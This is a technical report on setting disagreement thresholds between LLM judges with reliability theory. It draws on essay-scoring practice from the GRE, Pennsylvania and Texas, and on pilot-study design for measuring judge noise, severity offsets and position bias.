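# Setting disagreement thresholds between LLM judges using reliability theory

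## Background: why LLM judges disagree and what reliability means

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares outputs according to written instructions. Developers use LLM judges to rank competing systems and to supply a training signal for new ones, mainly because human graders are slower and more expensive. Teams that distrust a single judge often run two or more on the same outputs, and the judges then disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, reached different verdicts on 7 of 29 pairs of responses. For a century, specialists in educational testing have studied how to interpret such disagreements between human graders, and the theory they built, reliability theory, applies to LLM judges with few changes.

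### What a judge returns

In practice, a judge is a model combined with a prompt and a small script. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives a typical prompt in full. The prompt includes a role for the model (a careful evaluator of news summaries), the article, the summary, one criterion such as coherence, and an instruction to return a single number from 1 to 5. A script takes the first valid integer in the reply and, if it finds none, calls the model once more. Any of these parts can change the score, so this report defines a judge configuration as one model version with one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one method of extracting the score from the reply.

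The number from 1 to 5 is an ordinal score, meaning that the categories are ordered but the steps between them may not be equal. Some judges instead return a pass/fail verdict, such as whether a medical answer meets one line of a rubric. Others return a pairwise preference, naming the better of two responses or calling a tie. An item is what a judge grades, either one response or a pair.

The choice of format affects how disagreement looks. Yagubyan had both OpenAI models score each response separately from 1 to 10 and also pick a winner from each pair. The two responses in a pair scored on average only 0.19 points apart under GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 under GPT-4.1-mini, yet both models still picked winners. A preference doesn't show how small the difference is, so two judges that pick different winners may hardly differ about the quality of either response.

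### One answer, seven scores

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Every grader used the same question, official grading regulation and model answer, and marked out of 10. One essay, labelled C1, reached the right conclusion on both parts of a company-law question but never cited the section of the code that is decisive in the model answer. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6, and GPT-5.4 Mini gave it 8. (All four models now have successors.) Five causes can produce a spread like this.

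Chance is one reason judges disagree. A language model draws each next piece of text from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The same configuration can therefore return a different score on its next run. Setting the temperature to zero should prevent this and mostly does. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues reran the three larger judges at temperature zero, Claude's scores did not change, Gemini's typically varied by a quarter of a point, and GPT-5.4 Pro's by about 0.4. The half-point difference between Gemini and the other two on C1 may be due to chance alone.

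GPT-5.4 Mini gave C1 an 8 partly because it scores nearly all answers higher than the other judges do. Over a larger set of 150 answers, Mini averaged 6.39, while the rest of the panel averaged between 4.6 and 5.1, so this general tendency accounts for more than a point of its surplus on C1. A judge's tendency to score higher or lower than another judge on average across items is called a severity offset. Offsets between models are often larger than the run-to-run noise within one model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports that scores from three different judges spread two to four times as widely as scores from ten reruns of one judge. Part of that spread came from severity, since on one metric Mistral-Large-3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o mini averaged 0.823. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a similar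 pattern in safety grading, where judges repeated their own scores reasonably well but still differed substantially from one another.

C1 cannot show the effect of prompt wording, because every judge received identical instructions. Yagubyan tested this effect with a second prompt that asked for the same decision in different words, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. This probably overstates the effect of wording, since the majority of 20 calls on a close pair can change by chance. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark built around paraphrased instructions, points out that a judge disagrees with itself even on an identical prompt, so disagreement after a rewording combines that inconsistency with the effect of the new wording.

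Judges can also disagree about particular items when neither is noticeably harsher overall. Claude and Gemini averaged 5.93 and 6.13 over the 15 answers, but Claude gave C5 a 7.5 and Gemini gave it a 9, while Claude gave C10 a 7 and Gemini gave it a 4. No constant correction can fix both gaps, because they run in opposite directions, and the reruns suggest that both are too big to be chance. Disagreement about particular items that remains after removing the severity offset is called judge-by-item interaction.

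The examiners differ by seven points. The regulation gives 0 or 1 to a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to a correct conclusion with good reasoning, but it does not specify which applies when the decisive citation is missing. All three examiners noticed the omission, but A treated it as fatal, while B and C treated it as a flaw. A graded two other answers with the same gap in the same way, and on the ten answers to the other two questions the examiners agreed with each other as well as the three larger judges did, so the difference was not due to carelessness.

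Items like C1 are not rare. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the individual human ratings behind three software-engineering datasets. For every criterion, the raters reached only partial or low consensus on more than a third of the items. The paper argues that for subjective criteria a single correct rating may not exist. If that is right, more model calls will not settle C1, and somebody has to decide what the regulation means.

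### Observed score, true score and error

Variance and standard deviation measure how far apart judges' scores are. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean (for a sample, the sum of squared distances is divided by the number of scores minus one). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in points, like the scores. The examiners' scores of 1, 7 and 8 on C1 have a mean of 5.3, a variance of 14.3 and a standard deviation of 3.8. The three larger judges' scores of 5.5, 6 and 5.5 have a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The two panels have nearly the same mean, but the examiners' standard deviation is about thirteen times as large.

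Reliability theory starts from a very simple model, which the textbook chapter *Measures of reliability* writes as

$$X = T + E$$

where $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the error. If true scores and errors are uncorrelated, their variances add:

$$\sigma^2_X = \sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E$$

Reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores, $\sigma^2_T / \sigma^2_X$, and ranges from 0 to 1. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a value of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the variance reflects real differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. It accepts judges with reliability above 0.7.

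Suppose a judge's scores have a variance of 4 and a reliability of 0.7. The true variance is then 2.8 and the error variance is 1.2, so the typical error is about 1.1 points. If the same judge scores a batch of very similar answers, the true variance might fall to 0.8 while the error variance stays at 1.2. Reliability would drop to 0.4, although the judge is as noisy as before. A reliability figure therefore describes a judge on a particular mix of items and can change when the mix changes.

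In classical test theory, a "true score" is the average score that the same procedure would give over endless repeats. Despite its name, that average can be wrong. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the classical theory puts all other variation into one error term, while generalizability theory splits it by source.

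### Repeatable and right

A judge's score is reliable if it would repeat, and valid if it is the right score. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong every time. Validity does require reliability, because a thermometer whose readings jump about at random cannot be accurate in any useful sense. It therefore makes sense to check a judge's consistency before comparing it with people.

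Stable but invalid judges are easy to find. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers kept a medical conversation and its answer fixed but reversed the meaning of the rubric, so that a pass should have become a fail and vice versa. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases when the Gemma model had written the answer, and in 32.2% when LLaMA had. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been poor reversals despite a manual check. Even so, if a judge usually gives the same verdict after its rubric is reversed, the verdict cannot depend much on the rubric. The *JudgeSense* metric deliberately separates stability from validity, so a judge that is wrong on every item, in the same way under both phrasings, gets a perfect stability score.

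*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, in which twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen each graded 977 Portuguese-language practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times. Nine of the models met the common reliability threshold of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Repeating calls made the scores more consistent but not more accurate, because averaging doesn't remove a judge's systematic errors. On four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored, the best model's error was smaller than the gap between the two people on only one set. Agreement between two judges doesn't prove validity either, since both can make the same mistake.

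### Same order, different numbers

Two judges can also agree in one sense and disagree in another. Here are invented scores for four items on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Item | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |

The correlation between P and Q is exactly 1 because they put the items in the same order with the same spacing, yet they never give the same score. The intraclass correlation, a standard reliability coefficient for numeric scores, has a consistency version, which ignores the one-point offset and gives 1.0, and an absolute-agreement version, which counts the offset as error and gives 0.77.

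Which one matters depends on how the scores are used. P and Q are interchangeable for picking the best of the four items, but with a pass mark of 3, P passes two items and Q passes three.

Real judges resemble P and Q but are noisier. In Sunkavalli's study, all twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, but their average severity spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, yet Sonnet scored the same essays 149 points lower on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite. The human scores are only a reference point, because they came from essay-correction websites that did not document their raters. The differences between the models' average scores do not depend on them.

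### Is it the item or the judge?

When LLM judges disagree on an item, an evaluator may want to know whether that disagreement is unusual or whether a judge or prompt is at fault. These questions require different comparisons.

An item flag is a rule that sends a single item for review when the gap between two judges' scores is unusually large compared with their gaps on other items. Claude and Gemini are three points apart on C10 but never more than 1.5 apart on the other fourteen answers, so somebody should probably read C10.

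One item shows very little about a judge, so the evidence has to come from its average score over many items. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the ENEM essays 133 points lower on average than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. A batch alarm is a rule for acting on a judge or prompt when a pattern appears across many items.

Neither rule can replace the other. If a judge always scores two points too high, a check on individual items will flag every item, though none is unusual. Claude and Gemini differ by only 0.2 on average, so a check on averages would pass them both and miss C10.

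Both comparisons require a definition of ordinary noise, which the evaluator has to choose because no statistic can supply it. Stanford AIMS Lab describes any test as a sample from a universe of items, judges and occasions that the evaluator could equally well have used. Noise is the variation across conditions that the evaluator is willing to treat as interchangeable. The 149-point gap between Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 is all error for a team that runs whichever model is cheaper that week, but it doesn't affect a team that uses only Sonnet, and only to rank essays. If the second team then introduces a pass mark, Sonnet's severity becomes a fixed bias that rerunning won't reduce.

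The same choice arises for prompts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompt as samples from a broader universe of common strategies, so it counts differences between them as measurement error. A team with one frozen prompt has no reason to count differences between prompts as error.

Holding a condition fixed does not remove its effect, however. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between calls and found that 13.6% of calls, on average, went against the judge's majority verdict. Some of that is the effect of order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order on a set of adversarial pairs, and the verdict changed in 32.0% of cases for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. An evaluator who always shows the same response first will see fewer flips and higher reliability, but the judge's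 preference for one position will remain as part of the "true" score, where no reliability coefficient can detect it.

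## Decide what a disagreement should trigger

Claude 4.6 Opus gave the Thai bar essay C10 a 7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it a 4. Whether this three-point gap matters depends on how the scores will be used. If the pass mark is 5, the candidate passes under one judge and fails under the other. If a developer publishes only the average over all 15 answers, replacing one score with the other moves that average by 0.2. If the developer wants to know which of two systems writes better answers, the gap matters only if it favours one system. A two-point limit would flag C10 in all three cases, although only the pass mark clearly justifies a review. The evaluator therefore has to decide how the scores will be used, and which actions are available, before choosing a limit.

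### What each use can tolerate

The kinds of disagreement affect each use differently.

| Kind of disagreement | Ranking systems | Applying a pass mark | Publishing an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run noise | Matters when systems are close and items are few | Matters for items near the mark | Shrinks as items are added |
| Severity offset | Cancels if one judge scores every system | Changes the pass rate | Enters the average in full |
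| Judge-by-item interaction | Matters if it favours one system | Matters for items near the mark | Shrinks as items are added |

If a judge's typical error is 1.1 points per item and its errors are independent, the typical error of its average over 400 items is only about 0.06 (1.1 divided by the square root of 400). A half-point severity offset stays half a point however many items are averaged. The offset cancels in a ranking unless the provider updates the model halfway through or different judges score different systems. Interaction is harder to spot in a ranking. If a judge favours long answers and one system writes them, the preference looks like a difference in quality.

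### Five possible actions

Rerunning the judges is the easiest response to a disagreement, but it helps only if the disagreement is due to chance. Claude's scores did not change on reruns, so rerunning it on C10 would not have resolved anything. Changing something that should not affect the verdict is more informative. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small judge called Kev-4B compares each pair of responses in both orders, and any pair whose verdict changes with the order goes to a stronger judge.

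A third judge can break a tie, but the majority may still be wrong. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compares a panel of cheap gradings with a human grader on 1,000 cases. The panel and the human disagreed on 121. GPT-5.5, since superseded, regraded 40 of these blind and agreed with the panel on 18 and the human on 22, which did little to settle who was right. In other cases, one judge is clearly better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a cheap model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. In a blinded review of 69 disputed items, people sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. An evaluator using those two judges can accept GPT-6's verdict when they disagree, without adding a third judge.

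Human review is the usual last resort, and it works when the instructions have one correct reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain that the regulation behind C1, the essay that split the three examiners, supports two readings. A fourth examiner would probably have picked one of them, but adding a sentence to the regulation would settle C1 and every later essay with the same omission.

The other two actions, recalibrating and withdrawing, apply to the judge. Recalibrating means correcting its offset, prompt or scale. In the proof-grading study, the panel passed 45 proofs that the person failed, and 32 of these had a human grade of 4 or 5. The judges could return only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round such a proof down to 1 or up to 6, and a 6 was a pass. Letting them return 4 and 5 would probably end many of these disputes. If a judge still makes too many errors after recalibration,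 the evaluator should withdraw it.

### When a review pays for itself

Let $p$ be the probability that an item's current result contains a consequential error, meaning one that changes a decision. Reviewing the item is worth the money when

$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}$$

or, equivalently, when $p$ exceeds $C_{\text{review}} / C_{\text{error}}$. If a review costs 2 and an error costs 20, the cut is 2/20, or 10%. Only the ratio matters, so the currency doesn't. The evaluator has to estimate $p$ from labelled items.

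Suppose 100 items in a batch of 1,000 each have a 25% chance of a consequential error, and the other 900 each have a 4% chance. Reviewing the 100 costs 200 and prevents about 25 errors, which saves 500. Reviewing the other 900 costs 1,800 and prevents about 36 errors, which saves 720. The evaluator should review only the 100, even though the other 900 contain more than half of the expected errors.

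The size of a gap is only a rough guide to $p$. With a pass mark of 5, scores of 9 and 6.5 lead to the same decision, so $p$ is probably close to zero. Scores of 5.5 and 4.5 are closer together, but one of them must lead to the wrong decision.

The cut should differ by verdict when one type of error costs more than the other. If wrongly passing an item costs 20 and wrongly failing one costs 5, the cut is 10% for items that currently pass and 40% for items that currently fail. The cut should also be higher when reviewers miss errors. If they correct only 80% of the wrongly passed items they review, reviewing such an item saves an average of 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the 10% cut rises to 12.5%.

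The same calculation applies to a second opinion from a model. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 costs 277 times as much, or about 1.2 cents per judgment. If an error costs $1, asking GPT-6 is worth the cost when it has more than about a 1.2% chance of correcting one.

### The GRE: from one point to half a point

Essay testing has the longest record of rules like these. Under the original rule for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, two trained readers scored each essay on a six-point scale. If their scores were within one point, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which owns the test, averaged them. Otherwise, a third reader scored the essay. The GMAT, the equivalent test for business schools, used the same limit, as Siegert and Guo describe in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*.

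The one-point allowance makes sense on a scale of whole numbers. Some competent readers will give an essay that falls between a 3 and a 4 a 3 and others will give it a 4, and averaging handles that well enough. The third reader also cost very little, because few essays needed one, and the expense was in the second reading, which every essay needed. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes a study of about 1,700 prospective students in which the two readers were within one point on 99% of essays.

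AI researchers still use this rule. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, two people scored all 4,134 responses and discussed any on which their scores differed by two or more points. They tracked one-point gaps for signs of systematic bias but did not discuss them.

In 2008 ETS began using e-rater, a program that scores essays from features such as grammar, organization and vocabulary, in place of the second human reader. In ETS's earlier tests on more than 750,000 essays, e-rater's average scores were almost identical to the human averages overall, but not for some groups. It scored test takers from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did on one of the two essay types, and African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower on the other. Averaging e-rater with a human score would have carried these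 differences into the results.

ETS therefore used e-rater only as a check. If e-rater's score was within a set limit of the human score, ETS used the human score alone. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, set the limit at 0.5 points. ETS had allowed two human scores to differ by a full point, but chose half a point for e-rater because at that limit no group's average scores differed enough to be flagged. Since human scores are whole numbers, the limit means roughly that e-rater's rounded score has to match the human one.

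Under the tighter limit, ETS expected 41% of essays of one type and 47% of the other to need a second human reading. That is about 2.9 readings per test taker, down from at least four under the old rule. Accuracy fell only slightly. One study in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection looked at 5,950 people who had taken the test twice. It used their scores from one sitting, based on at least four human readings, as the standard for judging scores from the other. Scores from two readers per essay fell within half a point of that standard for 76.6% of people, compared with 75.5% for one reader plus the e-rater check and 72.9% for one reader alone. The check therefore provided about 70% of the improvement that a second reader did.

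A faulty checker increases the need for extra readings before it damages scores. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) deliberately biased e-rater and found that this need rose by between 5% and 8%. The final scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays got a second human reading. Scores are protected in this way only because e-rater's own score never counts towards the final score. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later argued for combining the human and machine scores, which would remove this protection.

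### Pennsylvania: limits tied to the pass mark

The GRE rules depend on the gap between two scores, regardless of any pass mark. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, used essays from Pennsylvania's state assessment to test rules that take the pass mark into account. Two teams of three people scored every essay, so Hill could apply a rule to each team's scores and count the students whom one team passed and the other failed.

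He first tried sending a paper to a third scorer whenever two scorers disagreed on any of five aspects of the writing. That meant rescoring 79% of papers, but the share of papers on which the teams reached opposite pass/fail decisions fell only from 14.0% to 13.3%. He then compared narrower rules, based on each student's total over three papers.

| Rule | Papers rescored | Students passed by one team and failed by the other |
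|---|---|---|
| Rescore nothing | 0% | 9% |
| Rescore a paper that one scorer passes and the other fails | 18% | 9% |
| Rescore a paper totalling 21 to 24 points (25 passes) | 15% | 8% |
| Rescore a paper that either scorer puts just below the mark | 28% | 9% |
| Rescore all three papers if the student totals 71 to 74 points (75 passes) | 7% | 8% |

The rules differed less than the percentages suggest. Out of 1,719 students, the teams disagreed on 146 under the best rule and 150 under the worst. At the prices used above, rescoring 7% of the papers would cost about 720 and prevent at most four disputed results, worth 80 in total. Hill nevertheless considered the last rule the most cost-effective, because it did as well as the others with far less rescoring. It was impractical with paper scripts, which somebody would have had to find again, but a program that has all of a system's scores can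 apply it easily.

Having students write more papers reduced disagreement much more than adding more scoring did. The teams disagreed on 12% to 18% of decisions, depending on the rule, when they judged students on one paper, and on 8% or 9% when they judged them on three.

The method of settling a dispute also affects how many papers fail. On single papers, both teams failed 33% when a pass required both scorers to agree. When Hill rescored papers just below the mark and added up the two highest scores, both teams failed 18%. Taking the two highest scores can raise a student's total but never lower it, so the rule lowered the effective pass mark as well as reducing noise.

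### Texas: routing by confidence

Texas has gone further and lets a program give most of the final scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that an automated engine scored 9.7 million answers from the state's reading and writing tests. People rescored 28.2% of them, and the human score replaced the engine's. The largest group of rescored answers were those on which the engine had low confidence. Others had unusual features or came from a random sample of about a tenth.

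The confidence value is close to an estimate of $p$, because it comes from a regression model that predicts whether the engine's score will match the final human score. But Texas set the cut at the lowest tenth of confidence values for each question, whatever the error rate in that tenth. The agency also retrained the engine during the season, and both versions sent their lowest tenth to human scorers, so about 16% of answers went to them because of low confidence.

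Reviewing a fixed share of answers is a poor substitute for the cost rule. People rescored 75,321 low-confidence answers to a one-point ninth-grade question and matched the engine on 95.1% of them, so with a cut of 10%, those reviews would not have been worth their cost. On a tenth-grade essay, the engine's low-confidence scores for grammar and spelling matched the human scores only 27.4% of the time. Answers with too many unfamiliar words were an even poorer use of reviewers. Expert scorers read about 65,000 of them and gave zeros to 97–100%, depending on the question. The agency is considering whether to stop sending them for review.

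Answers that the engine scores with low confidence are also harder for people to score consistently. Two human scorers gave the same score to 84.8% of randomly chosen short answers but to only 78.9% of the low-confidence ones. So when the engine and a person disagree, the engine is not always wrong, and human review corrects fewer errors than the mismatch rate suggests.

Texas hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the year before, when it had about 15,000, and saved about $9.8 million, according to the Austin Chronicle. Some of the cost moved to schools and families, who pay $50 for a human rescore unless the score rises (Texas Tribune, 2024). In 2025 Dallas's school district requested 5,420 rescores, and 35% of the scores went up (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025). At $50 for each score that didn't rise, Dallas paid about $93 per raised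 score.

That 35% is not the engine's error rate, because Dallas chose which tests to send and a rescore could not lower a score. A Texas judge also pointed out that a rescore can reveal a disagreement without showing which score was right. These limits don't explain the third-grade results as easily. Of roughly 450 tests, 85% came back higher, and nearly 40% rose by at least four points out of ten. So many large increases in one grade are a reason to check the engine's third-grade scoring as a whole, since each appeal would correct only one child's score.

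### Where the analogy with LLM judges breaks down

The essay-testing rules limit extra human readings because each one requires a trained person. A second LLM judge costs cents or less, so an evaluator can afford to run one on every item and call a third at a low disagreement threshold. Human review is still expensive, so it needs its own, higher threshold.

The third reader on the GRE was another trained person, and ETS treated human scores as the standard. Even when e-rater was used as a check, a person gave the score that counted. A third model's vote adds little if it has learned the same mistakes as the first two, which it may have.

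Limits also transfer badly from one set of items to another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* describes a test in which Kev-4B kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger judge. On the RB2 benchmark, the researchers set the confidence limit on 78 labelled items, which turned out to be easier than the rest. Kev-4B passed on only 16% of the remaining items, and accuracy fell 17 points short. With limits borrowed from other benchmarks, it passed on 33% to 100% of items. On MT-Bench, Kev-4B alone was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, so the best policy was to pass nothing on. A team that copies the GRE's half point has even less reason to expect it to fit, because that limit suited one program, one scale and one population of test takers.

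Finally, students can appeal surprising scores, and Texas learned about its third-grade results partly because Dallas appealed. Nobody appeals a chatbot's score, so an evaluator who reviews only the items on which the judges disagree will not find out about errors on the rest. Texas's random sample is therefore the part of its design most worth copying.

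## Collect pilot ratings and measure each judge's disagreement with itself

After deciding what a disagreement should trigger, an evaluator can estimate how much disagreement to expect when nothing is wrong. Some of it comes from each judge's own inconsistency, and measuring that means asking each judge the same question more than once. Suppose two judges grade every item once and disagree on 16% of them. They may reliably give opposite verdicts on those items, or both may be noisy, and one run per item isn't enough to tell which. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on how large a benchmark needs to be, makes the same point about benchmark scores.

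### Every item, every judge, every wording, at least twice

The remedy is to run a pilot before the real grading, in which every judge grades every item under every prompt wording twice. Facets are conditions of measurement that could have been different. Two facets are crossed when every level of one is combined with every level of the other, and one is nested in another when each of its levels appears under only one level of the other. In Sunkavalli's study, essays are crossed with judges because every model graded every essay, and nested in eight topics because each essay answers one topic.

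All judges should grade the same responses. If judge A grades the first 100 responses and judge B grades the next 100, the responses are nested in judges, and a gap between the judges' averages could come from the judges or from the responses. Runs are always nested, because one judge's second run has nothing in common with another's. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on grading language learners' replies, therefore recommends crossing responses with prompts and models, so that every prompt and model combination grades every response, and nesting the runs within each combination.

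Skipping the repeat runs saves money, but the analysis then can't separate random error from disagreement specific to one combination of conditions. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) describes an essay-scoring study with this limitation. The study combined 300 writers, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods, with only one score for each of the 14,400 combinations.

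A reasonable pilot for two judges might use 200 items, three wordings and two runs, for a total of 2,400 calls. If the items are pairs of responses, showing each pair in both orders doubles that to 4,800. At GPT-6's price of 1.2 cents per judgment, the larger pilot costs less than $60.

Two runs per item are enough to estimate a judge's average inconsistency over many items, but not its inconsistency on any one of them. A judge that passes an item 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing it five times in a row, so five identical verdicts do not show that the judge would always give the same one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) recommend at least three runs in *Reliability without Validity*, while *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judges behind public leaderboards, recommends at least five.

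### Which rewordings count as the same instrument

A pilot should include only prompt wordings that the evaluator would have been equally willing to use. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* treats typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms for a few verbs and adjectives as leaving the instrument unchanged, but it treats a full paraphrase or a reordered rubric as a new instrument that needs its own test. This narrow definition suits a team with a fixed prompt. A team whose members each write their own version of the prompt should include full paraphrases.

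Neither team should include a prompt version that changes the question. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave judges two prompts for choosing between responses. The neutral prompt asked which response was better, and the strict one told the judge to pick a winner only if one response had a material advantage. With the neutral prompt, Qwen2.5-32B chose the benchmark's preferred answer in 168 of 204 calls and declared one tie. With the strict prompt, it chose that answer in 120 calls and declared 67 ties. The prompts set different standards, so counting the gap between them as wording noise would inflate the baseline.

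Rewording a policy can also change a judge's verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares rewritten safety policies with plain reruns of the original. In one case, an AI agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge labelled this unsafe under the original policy and in three reruns, but safe when the policy's exception clause, which was irrelevant to the case, came first. Reruns alone would not have revealed this inconsistency. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts were on clear-cut items under rewrites certified as equivalent. The paper treats these figures as upper bounds because moving a clause can change its emphasis. Without the clause-moving rewrite, the range is 15% to 34%.

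The effect of wording also depends on the task, so a result from one pilot may not hold in the next. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the ranking of judges from lenient to severe barely changed in Portuguese (rank correlation .89) but changed considerably in English (.56). In *Diagnosing the Reliability*, none of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was consistent on every criterion, though more detailed instructions generally made scores steadier. It is therefore better to finish the rubric before running the pilot.

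### Items like the ones the judges will grade

Inconsistency is concentrated in hard items. Yagubyan ran 50 calls on each of 29 pairs of responses. An average of 2.9% of calls went against the majority verdict on 14 of the pairs, compared with 23.6% on the other 15. Some of this contrast is guaranteed because Yagubyan sorted the pairs by this same percentage. The responses were deliberately close in quality, so a team that mostly compares good answers with bad ones should expect much less noise.

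Too many hard items in the pilot make normal disagreement look high, so the evaluator will set limits that miss real faults, while too many easy items make the limits too tight. The share of passes and fails also matters, because a judge is least consistent on borderline items, and a pilot split evenly between passes and fails may contain many more of them than ordinary traffic does.

The safest pilot set is a random sample of the items that the judges will grade. An evaluator can add hard items to learn more about them, but should then weight them down to their true share. The evaluator should also pick the items before any judge has graded them, as Usami and colleagues did, because items picked because two judges disagreed on them once will include many on which the disagreement happened by chance.

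Separate results for each type of item are also worth keeping. In Usami and colleagues' test of 485 items, Qwen3.5-35B with the strict prompt chose the benchmark's preferred answer in 80% of calls overall, but 38% on items that tested precise instruction-following.

### Versions and unreadable replies

The log should record the date, the raw reply and every part of the judge configuration, which Usami and colleagues take to include the chat template and serving software. *Pinned and Still Unstable* adds the exact thinking budget for models that reason before answering, because it affects how consistent they are.

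Some providers' model names are aliases that can later point to another version, so recording the name is not enough. To catch such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge regrade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Claude Sonnet 4 failed this check because its provider withdrew access partway through the study.

The pilot data needs a separate column for unreadable replies. Devstral Small 2, a small open model, wrapped 211 of its 612 verdicts in code formatting that Usami and colleagues' parser did not accept. Because their rule allowed at most 1% unreadable replies, they published no reliability result for it. The failures affected 61% of replies to the neutral prompt but only 8% of replies to the strict one, so dropping them would have left two very different samples to compare. An earlier judge, gpt-oss-20b, also failed the 1% rule, although it chose the right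 answer 98% of the time with the neutral prompt.

That rule is strict, and a team could reasonably change its parser to accept the formatting. The changed parser would make this a new configuration, so the team should rerun the pilot with it. Retrying until the parser can read the reply is worse, because it hides the failure rate and may favour one verdict over the other.

### Swapped order and exact duplicates

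Judges that compare pairs need two more checks. The first is to show every pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges this way at temperature zero. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat conversations, and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, which contains harder items with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench. Repeat runs in one order would not reveal these changes, and some judges that repeat themselves almost perfectly still strongly favour one position.

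Benchmarks can also hide position bias. RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers, lists the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. Norman and colleagues shuffled the order before using the benchmark.

The second check is to put the same response in both positions. The only sensible verdict is a tie, so any preference is spurious. In their main test, Usami and colleagues took 102 items from RewardBench 2, 17 from each of six categories. They copied each preferred answer into both positions and asked for a verdict once with the neutral prompt and once with the strict one. They also ran the test on other judges and materials.

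| Material | Judges | Duplicates on which the judge picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 for each judge |
| Blank text | Llama-3.1-8B | 80 of 80 |
| 102 benchmark answers | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.6-35B | 0 of 102 with either prompt |
| The same 102 answers | Qwen3.8 | 0 of 102 with either prompt |
| The same 102 answers | gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 102 (neutral), 0 of 102 (strict) |
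| 96 short programs | Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super | 0 of 96 with either prompt |
| 485 benchmark answers | Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 485 with either prompt |

A clean result does not prove that the true rate is zero, because a judge with a spurious preference on 2.9% of duplicates would have a 5% chance of showing none in 102. The two failures by gpt-oss-120b are compatible with a true rate as high as 6%, above the 5% that the researchers were willing to accept, so they did not certify it. But two failures are not good evidence of a fault either. An evaluator needs 59 different duplicates without a failure to rule out a rate above 5% at the usual 95% confidence.

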